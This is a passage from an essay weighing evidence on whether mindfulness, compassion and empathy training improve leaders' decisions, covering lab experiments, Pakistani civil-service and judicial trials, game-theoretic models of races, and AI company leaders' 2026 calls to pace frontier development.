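The same trial tested whether worry interferes less with the choices of people who meditate. Participants wrote about either an unresolved worry or their daily routine, then made choices that measured how much extra value they placed on a sure payment over a risky one. Recalling a worry lowered this measure by 0.038, from about 0.16, among people on the waiting list, and raised it by 0.022 among people with the app. In 2022, ZME Science reported, based on earlier results, that the app made decisions more stable across emotional states. The later figures fit that claim, since the shift was smaller for people with the app, but they don't show that either group chose better.

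### Helping strangers

Even if mindfulness does little for judgement, it might change how people treat others. In *Meditation Increases Compassionate Responses to Suffering*, Condon, Desbordes and colleagues (2013) had participants sit in a waiting room where actors filled the other chairs. Another actor came in on crutches, apparently in pain, and leaned against the wall. Only 16% of people on a waiting list for a meditation course gave up their seat, compared with 50% of those who had finished eight weeks of either mindfulness or compassion training. Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015) repeated the scene after three weeks of training by app, and 37% of the meditators stood up, compared with 14% of people who had used a brain-training app. Both studies measured actual behaviour, and the second used a fair comparison. But together they had fewer than 100 participants, and the results would have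 changed if a handful of them had decided differently.

Compassion training has also led to more generous choices than an equally long course in another mental skill. In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2013), 41 people practised online for half an hour a day over two weeks. One group practised compassion and the other reappraisal, which means reinterpreting upsetting events so that they hurt less. Participants then watched a player in an economic game share money unfairly with a victim, and could spend some of their own money to make up the victim's loss. The compassion group spent $1.14 on average, compared with $0.62 for the reappraisal group.

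Meta-analyses disagree about how far such results generalise. Donald, Sahdra and colleagues (2019), in *Does your mindfulness benefit others?*, found that training increased helpful behaviour by about half a standard deviation. Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, looked only at randomised trials with healthy adults and found improvements in compassion and empathy but not in aggression, prejudice or people's sense of connection with others. Compassion improved only when the control group was on a waiting list, and only when the meditation teacher was a co-author of the study.

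One would expect both patterns if enthusiasm for the course explained much of the effect. They don't prove that it did, because a researcher who teaches the course may also be a better teacher, and trials with active controls are few and small. But Kreplin and colleagues found no effect on prejudice or aggression, which are closer to what matters in a conflict between states than a general feeling of kindness is.

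### When mindfulness makes people less helpful

Poulin, Ministero and colleagues (2021) found in *Minding Your Own Business?* that the effect of mindfulness on helping can depend on how people see themselves. In their first experiment, 366 people did a short mindfulness exercise or a mind-wandering one, and then had the chance to stuff envelopes for a charity. Mindfulness made people help more if they thought of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships and groups, and less if they thought of themselves mainly as separate individuals.

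People who think of themselves as independent may differ from others in many other ways, so in a second experiment, with 325 people, Poulin and colleagues used a short task to nudge participants to think of themselves either as independent or in terms of their relationships. Mindfulness made those nudged towards independence 33% less likely to volunteer, and those nudged towards relationships 40% more likely. These were single sessions, and an eight-week course with a friendly group might well encourage people to think in terms of their relationships. But a course that presents mindfulness to chief executives as a way to improve their personal performance might encourage them to think of themselves as independent.

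Meditation could harm other people if it eases guilt that would have led someone to make amends. Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal ran eight experiments with more than 1,400 people in total for *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation* (2022). In one, participants thought of someone they had wronged, then either focused on their breathing or let their minds wander. They then divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday present for that person, a charity and themselves. Those who had meditated allocated about a sixth less to the present. Across the experiments, meditation reduced guilt, which seemed to explain why people were less willing to make amends. The researchers also found that people who had silently wished others well were more willing to make amends than people who had focused on their breathing.

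In both the sunk-cost and guilt experiments, attending to the breath seems to work by making people less preoccupied with the past and less upset about it. Whether this is good depends on what those feelings would have made them do. A president may find it easier to end a war that she should never have started, because she is less desperate to justify the losses. But she may also be less troubled by the civilians it killed, and less inclined to compensate their families or to be more careful next time.

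Poulin and colleagues' results fit the same reading. Mindfulness seems to make people steadier in pursuing what they already care about, and those who cared most about their own affairs attended to those. This reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since most of these exercises lasted a few minutes and people in the waiting-room studies did become kinder after mindfulness training alone. But it explains more of the results than the theory that mindfulness makes people better, and it suggests that compassion practice is more likely than mindfulness to change what a leader wants.

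### Feelings about political opponents

Politics is a harder test, because people have to extend goodwill to someone they regard as a threat. Simonsson (2023) describes two randomised trials that he and his colleagues ran with British voters who identified as Remainers or Leavers over Brexit. One compared an eight-week mindfulness course, based on the programme that Parliament uses, with a waiting list. The other compared a brief befriending meditation with a different recording. Both kinds of training reduced affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other.

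In his earlier doctoral research, Simonsson also found that a brief befriending meditation reduced affective polarisation between Democrats and Republicans. The befriending trials were better designed, since they gave the comparison group something to do. The eight-week course also includes befriending, so its effect may have come from that exercise rather than from attending to the breath. If so, a busy politician might need only minutes of practice rather than weeks. But in the befriending trials too, participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

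Warmer feelings may not affect what people support, either. Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested this in studies of more than 8,000 Americans, using methods of reducing polarisation such as reminding people of friendships across party lines. The methods made participants feel warmer towards the other party but did not reliably make them less willing to accept undemocratic practices or political violence by their own side. None of the methods was meditation, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who feel warmer will also show more restraint.

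The strongest evidence that mindfulness can change political aims comes from Israel. Alkoby, Halperin and colleagues (2017) reported that Israelis who had completed an eight-week mindfulness workshop were more willing to support compromise with the Palestinians than a comparison group was. The workshop group also reported less negative emotion about the conflict, which seemed to account for the difference. If anger stops someone from accepting a deal, calming it could change the person's position without changing their deeper values. The finding matters because it concerns a real and violent conflict. But participants risked nothing by agreeing to concessions in a questionnaire, while a prime minister who makes them may lose office or be killed, as Yitzhak Rabin was in 1995.

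Compassion training may make people more liberal. Simonsson ran two trials with university students in the United States and Britain, expecting both mindfulness and compassion courses to have this effect. In his summary of the results, he reports it only for the eight-week compassion course. This is some evidence that compassion practice can alter aims. It could also make the practice much harder to spread, because conservative politicians might reasonably refuse a course that tends to make people more liberal. A shift to the left would also not necessarily reduce catastrophic risk. Liberals may favour stronger climate policy, but governments of both the left and the right have built nuclear weapons.

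### How far the results carry over to a crisis

The conditions in these experiments were very different from those a leader would face during a missile warning. Most participants made their choices immediately after a short exercise or within weeks of a course. Most also chose alone, for little or no money, with no opponent trying to mislead them. Advocates could argue that such experiments underestimate the benefit, because a method for handling strong emotion is of little use in a task that provokes little emotion, such as proofreading for a few dollars.

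Shreekumar and Vautrey's trial partly tests this argument, because it measured participants' mood after the writing tasks on a six-point scale from very calm to very upset. After writing about their daily routine, people with the app were 0.54 points calmer than people on the waiting list. After writing about a real, unresolved worry, they were only 0.10 points calmer, a difference that could have been due to chance. In a second task, people imagined facing a medical bill. The app made them 0.21 points calmer when the bill was large and about twice that when it was small. In both tasks, the app helped more when people had less to be upset about. A few weeks of light practice with an app prepares people much less than years of serious meditation, but it is probably closer to what a head of government would find time for.

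High stakes may also make training redundant. Charness and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation for the weak results on their paid tasks, that the prospect of money made everyone concentrate, trained or not. If so, training would improve attention least in emergencies, when attention matters most, because leaders would already be concentrating. But extreme fear can narrow attention as well as sharpen it, and practice in noticing fear might then be useful. None of these experiments put anyone under that much pressure.

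Politicians also differ from the volunteers. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than ordinary citizens to commit further resources after sunk costs. They also stuck more to whatever policy the researchers presented as the status quo, and their attitude to risk depended heavily on how the options were worded. So politicians have more room for improvement, which could make a course more valuable to them than to students. But their habits may also be harder to change, because voters tend to punish a minister who admits that a large project was a mistake.

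Laboratory studies of compassion usually involve one person in need, and the kind choice is obvious, but a president deciding whether to retaliate has to weigh her own citizens against another country's. She can also see the fear of the people around her much more clearly than that of strangers abroad. Stronger concern for others could lead her to hold back, but unless the training had extended that concern to the other country's population, it could also lead her to strike first to protect the people she feels responsible for. Befriending meditation asks people to wish their opponents well, and the experiments with voters suggest that this can work for a while between fellow citizens. But those voters were rating people who had voted differently, and they had no reason to think the other side was about to kill them.

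## Trials with officials and judges

Few of the experiments on choices involved anyone with public power. The main exception, a randomised trial of empathy lectures for new civil servants in Pakistan, had impressive but fragile results. Researchers have also taught officials or judges statistics, economics or the psychology of bias. The best evidence that a course can change real official decisions comes from American judges who studied economics.

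### An empathy lecture in Pakistan

The participants in *Altruism in Governance* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) were all 213 people who entered Pakistan's elite civil service through one year's competitive examination. That year, 14,521 people sat the first examination. The entrants were about 27 years old on average, and many were heading for district administration, the police, tax collection or the foreign service. The paper calls them "junior deputy ministers", but they weren't politicians. An earlier working paper, *Training Effective Altruism* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2022), gives the title of such officials as assistant commissioner. In an earlier survey at the academy where new officials train, 70% of trainees said they had joined for the perks and power rather than to serve the public.

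The researchers randomly assigned the officials to four groups of 53 or 54 and showed each group a different recorded lecture. The career group heard that empathy would help them get ahead. Their lecturer asked why firms such as Google spend millions on empathy training, described a Pakistani official admired for both his results and his kindness, and cited research in which empathetic managers had happier staff and higher sales. She concluded that empathy was "the most sensible thing to do for your performance". The growth group heard that people can develop empathy, with examples such as a former extremist who now campaigns against extremism. The combined group heard both messages, and the last group heard about inflation and gross domestic product.

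The lectures about empathy lasted between 13 and 18 minutes. Everyone then wrote a short summary and, two weeks later, discussed the lecture for ten minutes with others who had seen it. In that session all four groups also heard a 50-minute talk on emotional intelligence and played 12 economic games. About two months after the first lecture, volunteers from a blood bank phoned the officials to ask for donations. A month later, the researchers randomly gave some officials a popular book on empathy and others a book on statistics, and had both groups write essays about their book. The academy also shared its records of field trips and course marks from the following months.

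Unlike the parliamentary courses, the lectures in this trial were compulsory for the whole intake, so kinder people signing up can't explain the results. The groups probably had little chance to exchange information, because the pandemic had sent the officials home to different parts of the country and the academy forbade them to share the material.

### What the officials did

The table gives the average for the macroeconomics group and each other group's difference from it, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and examination scores. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

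| Outcome | Macroeconomics | Career | Growth | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to another person (0 to 100) | 50 | +6* | −2 | −2 |
| Giving to a vaccine charity (0 to 100) | 60 | +20* | −2 | −5 |
| Agreed to give blood (%) | 19 | +21* | +1 | +9 |
| Made an appointment to give blood (%) | 15 | +26* | −3 | 0 |
| Chose to visit an orphanage (%) | 26 | +49* | 0 | +2 |
| Chose to teach in a poor school (%) | 36 | +24* | +3 | +6 |
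| Teamwork mark (SD) | | +0.48* | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Soft-skills mark (SD) | | +0.55* | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| Research-methods mark (SD) | | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

The career group did much better on everything related to empathy but no better in research methods, which was unrelated to the lecture. Its members also cooperated more in a game where two players gain by trusting each other with money. In another game, players rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. The career group's reports averaged close to 3.5, the average expected from honest players, while the macroeconomics group's average was higher.

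Callers for the blood bank told half the officials that their own blood type was urgently needed, and told the rest only that blood was needed. The career lecture made officials about 50 percentage points more likely to agree when the caller named their blood type, but no more likely when the appeal was general. Mehmood and colleagues argue that people who merely wanted to please the researchers would have agreed to either request. This is a good argument, but each comparison includes only about 26 people from the career group. That group also started with slightly more past donors (53%, against 45% in the macroeconomics group), and the researchers did not adjust for this.

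The paper's abstract states that blood donations doubled, but the study measured whether officials agreed by telephone to donate and whether they made an appointment. The paper doesn't report how many turned up.

Mehmood and colleagues put the orphanage effect at about 20 percentage points in their text, but at 49 in their main table and several appendix tables. Beneath the main estimate, they report a p-value of 0.087 for the difference between the career and combined groups. That would fit a gap of about 20 points, whereas a gap of nearly 50 would have produced a far smaller p-value. Either effect would be large, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the other numbers too.

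In 2024 the researchers described the games as carrying no incentives, but in 2022 they wrote that players received vouchers worth $100 to $150 for a luxury department store. Both statements could be true if the vouchers didn't depend on how people played. In that case, an official who "gave away" half her money lost nothing, and the first two rows of the table show only what people said they would give.

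Even the field trips are ambiguous evidence. The academy let each official choose between visiting the orphanage and attending a lecture by a senior bureaucrat, and it recorded the choices. Officials who had just learned that empathy is good for their careers had an obvious reason to show it to the people who would be marking them. They might behave quite differently in an office where nobody rewards kindness.

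The trial also used games to measure patience and attitude to risk, which probably matter more than generosity when a leader faces a crisis. None of the lectures had a detectable effect on either.

### The puzzle of the combined lecture

Officials in the combined group heard that empathy would help their careers and that they could develop it. On nearly every measure, they then behaved like the officials who had heard a lecture on gross domestic product. This is odd, because the combined lecture repeated most of the career material, including the parts about Google and the research on managers.

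Mehmood and colleagues explain it with a model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which people act kindly partly to show themselves and others what sort of person they are. In the model, a person chooses an amount of kind behaviour *a*:

*a* = (*v* + *wy*)/*k* + *μ*/(1 + *θ*²*y*²)

Here *v* is how much she cares about others, *y* is what she personally gains from acting kindly, *w* is how much she values that gain, and *k* is the burden of the effort. In the second term, which covers reputation, *μ* is how much she wants to seem kind and *θ* is how hard it is to judge someone's character from what they do. The career lecture raises *y*. The growth lecture, on their account, raises *θ*, because a kind act reveals less about a person whose character may change next year. Acting kindly then improves her reputation less, so she does less of it.

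Since *θ* and *y* multiply each other, a rise in *θ* does little damage while *y* is small but can do more once the career message has raised *y*. The model can therefore explain why the growth message had no effect alone but cancelled the career message. However, it could also have explained a large effect in the group that received both messages, and the researchers concede that its predictions are ambiguous. The explanation also requires the loss of reputation to cancel the career benefit almost exactly for each of charity, blood and exam marks.

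As support, they report that officials in the growth group rated traits such as altruism and cooperation as less important than the macroeconomics group did. All eight ratings they collected were lower, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The career group's results may instead have been partly luck. Two groups heard the career message, and averaging them gives a gain of about 0.21 standard deviations in teamwork marks and 15 percentage points in agreeing to give blood, compared with 0.48 and 21 for the career group alone. This average is misleading if the growth message cancels the career message, but if the growth message does nothing, as the growth group's results suggest, the average is the better estimate of the career message's effect.

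### How small an effect the trial could find

With about 53 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects. By the usual standard, a trial is reliable if it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at a 5% significance threshold.

Suppose each group has *n* people and effects are measured in standard deviations. The difference between two group averages has a standard error (its typical error from chance) of √(2/*n*). To count as significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 + 0.84). The smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × √(2/*n*), or √(15.7/*n*). With 53 people per group, that is 0.54 standard deviations.

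In 2022, Mehmood and colleagues put the smallest effect their trial could detect at 0.27. That figure would be right for a trial with about 215 people in each group, whereas theirs had 213 altogether. Adjusting for people's characteristics can make smaller effects detectable by removing some of the variation that hides them. But to halve the detectable effect, the adjustments would have to explain three-quarters of the variation in the outcome, and in this trial they explained at most a quarter for giving, charity and course marks.

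The 2024 version gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the outcome, with teamwork marks at the bottom. But the standard error for teamwork marks is 0.19, which gives 0.53 when multiplied by 2.8. In another table, the researchers use the same method for altruism and get 0.50, just below the effect of 0.52 they report there.

An effect so close to the limit is probably an overestimate, because in a small trial a modest true effect reaches significance only if chance inflates it. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that their estimates are at most about 20% too high, but this assumes that the true effects are as large as the ones they found. In the same table, they calculate that if the true effects were half as large, the significant results for most outcomes would be about twice the true size.

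The large number of outcomes further weakens the evidence. Twelve games and three lectures about empathy allow 36 comparisons. Even if no lecture had any effect, there would be an 84% chance that at least one comparison looked significant, assuming the comparisons were independent. After the researchers apply a strict correction for this, none of the career group's results in the games or for blood appointments is significant at the 5% level. The p-values for giving, cooperation and blood appointments all rise to about 0.14. With a milder correction, those three are 0.06, just above the threshold. Such corrections make real effects harder to detect in a small trial, and the fact that so many results point the same way is some evidence for the career lecture. But the results are less independent than they look, because they all come from the same 53 people.

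Training for leaders is hard to test because trials need so many participants. In randomised trials, mindfulness training improved leaders' behaviour towards their staff by 0.31 standard deviations. A trial with 53 people per group would miss an effect of that size about two-thirds of the time. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take about 1,570 people per group. Even if the heads of government of all 193 United Nations members took part, and half of them were trained, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more.

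### The letters to the finance ministry

About a year after the lectures, when the officials had left the academy, Mehmood and colleagues looked at letters the officials had sent to the finance ministry recommending money for renovating schools and orphanages. The researchers reported in their 2022 working paper that officials from the career group were 50 to 100% more likely to recommend such spending than those from the macroeconomics group, and asked for more than four times as much. This result matters more than any in the table because it would be evidence for the third link of the chain, a change in decisions, from people doing their actual jobs.

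The 2024 version omits the letters without explaining why. The omission doesn't show that the result was wrong, since authors drop results for many reasons, including a journal's length limits. But few researchers would willingly drop the most important finding in their paper.

There were reasons to doubt the result in any case. On an index that combined the letters with the sums recommended, the effect was 1.75 standard deviations, which would put the average official in the career group above about 96% of the macroeconomics group. A short lecture and a book seem unlikely to have so large an effect. The researchers found it only among officials who had also received the empathy book, so it rested on a few dozen people at most. They also say that officials make these budget requests each April, but elsewhere they date the letters to September.

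The letters shouldn't count as evidence that empathy training changes policy until someone republishes them with a fuller account. Without them, the trial shows at most that a lecture made new officials act more generously and earn better marks for about six months. Mehmood and colleagues describe it as a first result that others need to replicate.

### Teaching officials methods

The same team also taught Pakistani officials econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to separate causes from coincidences. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021), each official chose a high or a low chance of receiving an econometrics book, and a lottery then decided who got it. The others received a self-help book. The researchers could therefore compare officials who had been equally keen on econometrics but received different books. All the officials watched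 lectures by their book's author, summarised its chapters and applied its ideas to their work.

Mehmood (2022), in a conference abstract with the same title, reported that the econometrics training raised marks in national research-methods and policy exams by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. Officials also said they valued quantitative evidence more, by 1.32 standard deviations, and he reported a 300% increase in their commissioning of randomised trials. The commissioning result, if it holds up, is closer to a real decision than an exam mark is, but it needs the same caution as the empathy results because the effects are very large for a book and some coursework.

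The two experiments could well be the same random assignment with the treatment and placebo labels reversed. According to the World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?*, the self-help book in the econometrics trial was *Mindsight*, by the psychiatrist Daniel Siegel. In the empathy trial, *Mindsight* was the empathy book and the econometrics book was the placebo. Both experiments used the academy's remote teaching during the pandemic, and both had officials write two competitive essays. If they are the same experiment, a difference between the groups could come from either book. Officials who seem to have gained respect for evidence might only seem that way because reading *Mindsight* lowered their colleagues' respect for it. Chen, Mehmood and Naseer (2022) registered the econometrics experiments in December 2022, 16 months after the first paper, so the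 registration isn't evidence that they planned the first analysis in advance.

*Debiasing Policymakers* (Rojas Méndez and Scartascini, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with around 25,000 participants, of a behavioural economics course for the Inter-American Development Bank. Trained participants did about 0.6 standard deviations better on a set of problems and decisions than untrained ones, a difference too large to be due to chance in a sample that size. But the problems came in a survey and tested the kind of thinking the course had just taught, and someone who can spot a sunk cost in an exercise may still miss one in their own ministry's projects.

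### Judges who studied economics

Judges are unusually good subjects for this kind of research because they decide many similar cases, often without choosing them, and their decisions are on public record. Between 1976 and 1999, almost half of American federal judges attended an intensive economics course organised by the legal scholar Henry Manne. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022) compared judges' decisions before and after they attended.

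Attendance was voluntary, so judges who applied may have differed from those who didn't. But the course was popular with judges of all backgrounds and regularly had more applicants than places, which the organisers filled in order of application, so the year a judge attended was partly luck. Following the same judge over time also removes the effect of any fixed differences in character or politics. This method is weaker than assigning places by lottery, because a judge might apply when her views were already shifting, but it is much stronger than comparing people who took a course with people who never did.

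After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They decided economic cases more conservatively, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and favoured laxer enforcement of competition law. They also imposed harsher criminal sentences. The sample was far larger than in the Pakistani trial.

The course taught the judges a particular way of looking at cases, and their decisions moved in the direction it suggested. This is somewhat encouraging for advocates of leader training, because it shows that a short course can affect how powerful, experienced people do their jobs. But the effect may not be one those advocates would welcome. Whether the judges became better at their work depends largely on one's view of regulation and long sentences.

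Kayani (2026) tested a short course in economic skills for judges in Pakistan and reported that it improved "judicial rationality" in at least one of his statistical models. This is weak evidence, because a researcher who tries several models has several chances to find an effect.

Some evidence suggests that a spiritual discipline can also affect judges. *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India* (Mehmood, Seror and Chen, 2023) examined roughly half a million criminal cases. Muslims fast from dawn to sunset during Ramadan, and because the Islamic calendar moves through the seasons, the daily fast is much longer in some years than in others. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the fast was longer. Higher courts reversed fewer of their decisions, and the researchers found no rise in reoffending, which suggests that the judges had become more merciful without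 becoming careless.

The Ramadan evidence is the closest thing to a test of inner practice on many real official decisions. But Ramadan also involves hunger, less sleep, communal prayer and strong social pressure to show mercy, so we can't tell which of these changed the verdicts. A judge who fasts along with a billion other Muslims is also in a very different position from a minister who meditates alone with an app.

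### Ideas or inner training

On present evidence, teaching ideas has a better record of changing official decisions than training attention or compassion. The study of American judges is the strongest in this group, and no comparable study exists for mindfulness. Officials in Aragón took either a mindful leadership course or a management course, and six months later the two groups did not differ significantly, even in their self-reports.

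The Pakistani empathy trial at least partly tested the teaching of ideas. Its lecturer gave officials reasons to believe that empathy was in their own interest, and didn't ask anyone to meditate or practise compassion. The group that learned how empathy can grow, a message closer to inner development, changed least. Officials who believe empathy is in their own interest may use it in an office, where a kind manager gets more from her staff, but the belief is less likely to protect people in a hostile country, who can do nothing for an official's career.

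Ideas plausibly affect decisions more directly than calmness does. A judge who has learned an argument about competition law can use it in her next competition case, but becoming calmer gives her no reason to favor either side. Petrov's knowledge of the satellite system likewise gave him specific reasons to doubt its warning.

But this comparison favours economics, because nobody has followed a large group of judges through years of rulings after a meditation course, so we don't know whether inner training would have a similar effect. Judges also work slowly and in writing, which makes it easier to apply ideas they have learned, whereas in an emergency someone may have to manage her fear before she can use what she knows. In their work on decision-making, Pykett and colleagues (2016) combined mindfulness with teaching about behaviour and bias. The combination is sensible, but to find out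 which part works, researchers would also need groups that received only one.

Daniel Chen, who studied the American judges, also worked on the Pakistani trials and the Ramadan study, so much of this evidence depends on one economist and his collaborators. Other teams could check it fairly cheaply. Pakistan's academy takes in about 200 officials a year. If it randomly assigned each year's officials to either an inner development course or an equally long course on evidence, four intakes would give about 425 people per group, enough to detect an effect of 0.19 standard deviations. Assessors who didn't know which course each official had taken could then read the officials' case files a few years later and record how often each official had checked a doubtful report before acting on it.

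## When incentives outweigh a leader's intentions

Even if such a trial showed that training improved people's decisions, the fourth link could still fail. The structural objection to inner development is that leaders who act against their incentives don't last. Rivals overtake them, voters reject them, or their own parties and boards replace them.

In July 2012, the Australian prime minister Julia Gillard introduced a price on carbon emissions. Her party replaced her in June 2013, the opposition won the September election on a promise to abolish the price, and Parliament repealed it in July 2014. In France, Emmanuel Faber persuaded the shareholders of the food company Danone to write social and environmental aims into its statutes in 2020. Nine months later the board removed him, after investors complained that the company had fallen behind its rivals.

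Both leaders lost their jobs partly for reasons other than their good intentions. Gillard had said before her election that there would be no carbon tax, and Danone's results were disappointing by ordinary standards. But a calmer or kinder person in either job would have faced the same voters or shareholders. The objection that incentives outweigh intentions is strongest where a leader has little discretion. Simple game theory helps explain when good intentions are enough.

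### Caring about a rival

In the prisoner's dilemma, two companies each decide whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. The table gives the payoffs, first for the leader's own company and then for the rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| She holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| She races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A leader who cares only about her own company will race whatever her rival does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Her rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

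Suppose compassion training makes her add *w* times the rival's payoff to her own. If *w* is 0, she is self-interested, and if *w* is 1, she cares about the rival as much as about herself. When the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and racing is worth 5, so she should hold back if *w* is at least 2/3. When the rival races, holding back is worth 5*w* and racing is worth 1 + *w*, so she should hold back if *w* is at least 1/4.

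For holding back to be her best choice whatever the rival does, *w* must therefore be at least 2/3. That is a lot to ask, because she would have to value a dollar for a competitor at 67 cents or more of her own money. Training raises scores on compassion questionnaires, but nobody knows how that would affect *w*, especially when the rival is a hostile company or state.

A smaller improvement could have odd results. If *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, she will take advantage of a considerate rival's restraint by racing, but hold back against a ruthless rival who races.

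Even a leader with *w* = 1 can't stop the race alone. If her rival is selfish, she gets 0 and he gets 5. She may not mind, since she values his payoff too, but the technology still goes ahead and the less scrupulous company has more money for the next round.

Selfish leaders can sometimes cooperate if they meet repeatedly and can see what the other did last time. Suppose each threatens to race for ever if the other races once, and values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now. Holding back for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), while racing now is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), so holding back is at least as good if *d* is 1/2 or more. Patience can therefore partly substitute for compassion, though the evidence that mindfulness training affects patience is weak. Patience also helps little if leaders expect one company to win outright, because then there are no later rounds.

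The payoffs may also be wrong for the most dangerous technologies. If a race could kill everyone, including the winner, winning is worth much less than 5. Suppose it is worth 2. Even a selfish leader then prefers to hold back if her rival does. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that he will, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so she should hold back if *p* is at least 1/2. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

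In an assurance game, mistrust is enough to start a race between two leaders who both want to avoid it. Inner development could help more in this version, because training that helps rivals trust each other could help them both stop. But the trust has to be justified, since a leader who holds back still gets 0 if the rival doesn't. Inspectors who could tell each leader what the other was doing might be more useful than a training retreat.

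### When everyone has to hold back

Training any one leader usually matters less when there are more than two rivals. A weakest-link outcome is a good result that requires every actor to show restraint. Suppose six leaders each independently have a 0.5 probability of showing restraint, and a very effective course raises this to 0.7.

| Who takes the course | Calculation | Chance that all six show restraint |
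|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5⁶ | 1.6% |
| One leader | 0.7 × 0.5⁵ | 2.2% |
| All six leaders | 0.7⁶ | 11.8% |

Training one leader raises the chance that all six show restraint by 0.6 percentage points. Training all six raises it by about ten points, but at least one leader still fails to show restraint almost nine times out of ten. The organisers would also have to enrol the leaders least interested in the course, who are probably the most likely to race.

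The same course reduces the risk much more where one person's refusal is enough to prevent the disaster. If a president alone decides whether to launch, raising her probability of refusing from 50% to 70% cuts the chance of a launch from 50% to 30%. If three submarine officers must all agree to fire, and each independently refuses half the time, they fire 12.5% of the time. Raising one officer's probability of refusing to 70% cuts this to 7.5%. Arkhipov could have mattered so much on B-59 because his refusal alone would have prevented the launch, if the captain really needed his consent.

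Leaders also watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. If one trained leader's example raised each of the other five leaders' probability of restraint from 0.5 to 0.55, all six would show restraint 3.5% of the time. But rivals might see her restraint as an opportunity. If their probability fell to 0.45, all six would show restraint 1.3% of the time, which is worse than if nobody had taken the course.

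### AI developers in 2026

The race to build more capable AI is a good test of the structural objection because several people running it have said publicly that it should slow down. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, and wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

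On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He divided his plan by who would have to act. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Limiting the pace of progress would require other companies to take part, and sometimes government support, because competitors can't legally agree on everything. The last step would require cooperation with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour period.

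The leaders gave somewhat different reasons for not stopping alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that companies can build it safely, so competition isn't his only reason for continuing. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman complained that they had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers were following similar standards. They asked for shared standards so that more cautious companies wouldn't fall behind.

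Amodei's reason is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival races whatever you do. Altman and Brockman's complaint sounds more like the assurance game, especially since they said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than lose control of it. If they meant that, better information about their rivals might change what they do even if none of the leaders becomes kinder.

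Both companies did hold back a little on their own. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which Altman and Brockman said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* also describes an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer he would wait if his rivals had to wait too.

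It is hard to say how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside the company can check the original date, and Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn. The company's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence that investors didn't mind, because index funds were due to buy the stock that day anyway.

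Amodei also thinks that a careful company can lead its rivals to become more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do this. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

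The outside evaluators are some evidence for his view, because Altman quickly promised to admit them at OpenAI too. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow.

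The strictest version of the structural objection is wrong, since two companies in a fierce race both slowed down for a time. Competition seems to leave their leaders free to delay by weeks, or perhaps a few months. That may be far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

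### A chief executive who meditates

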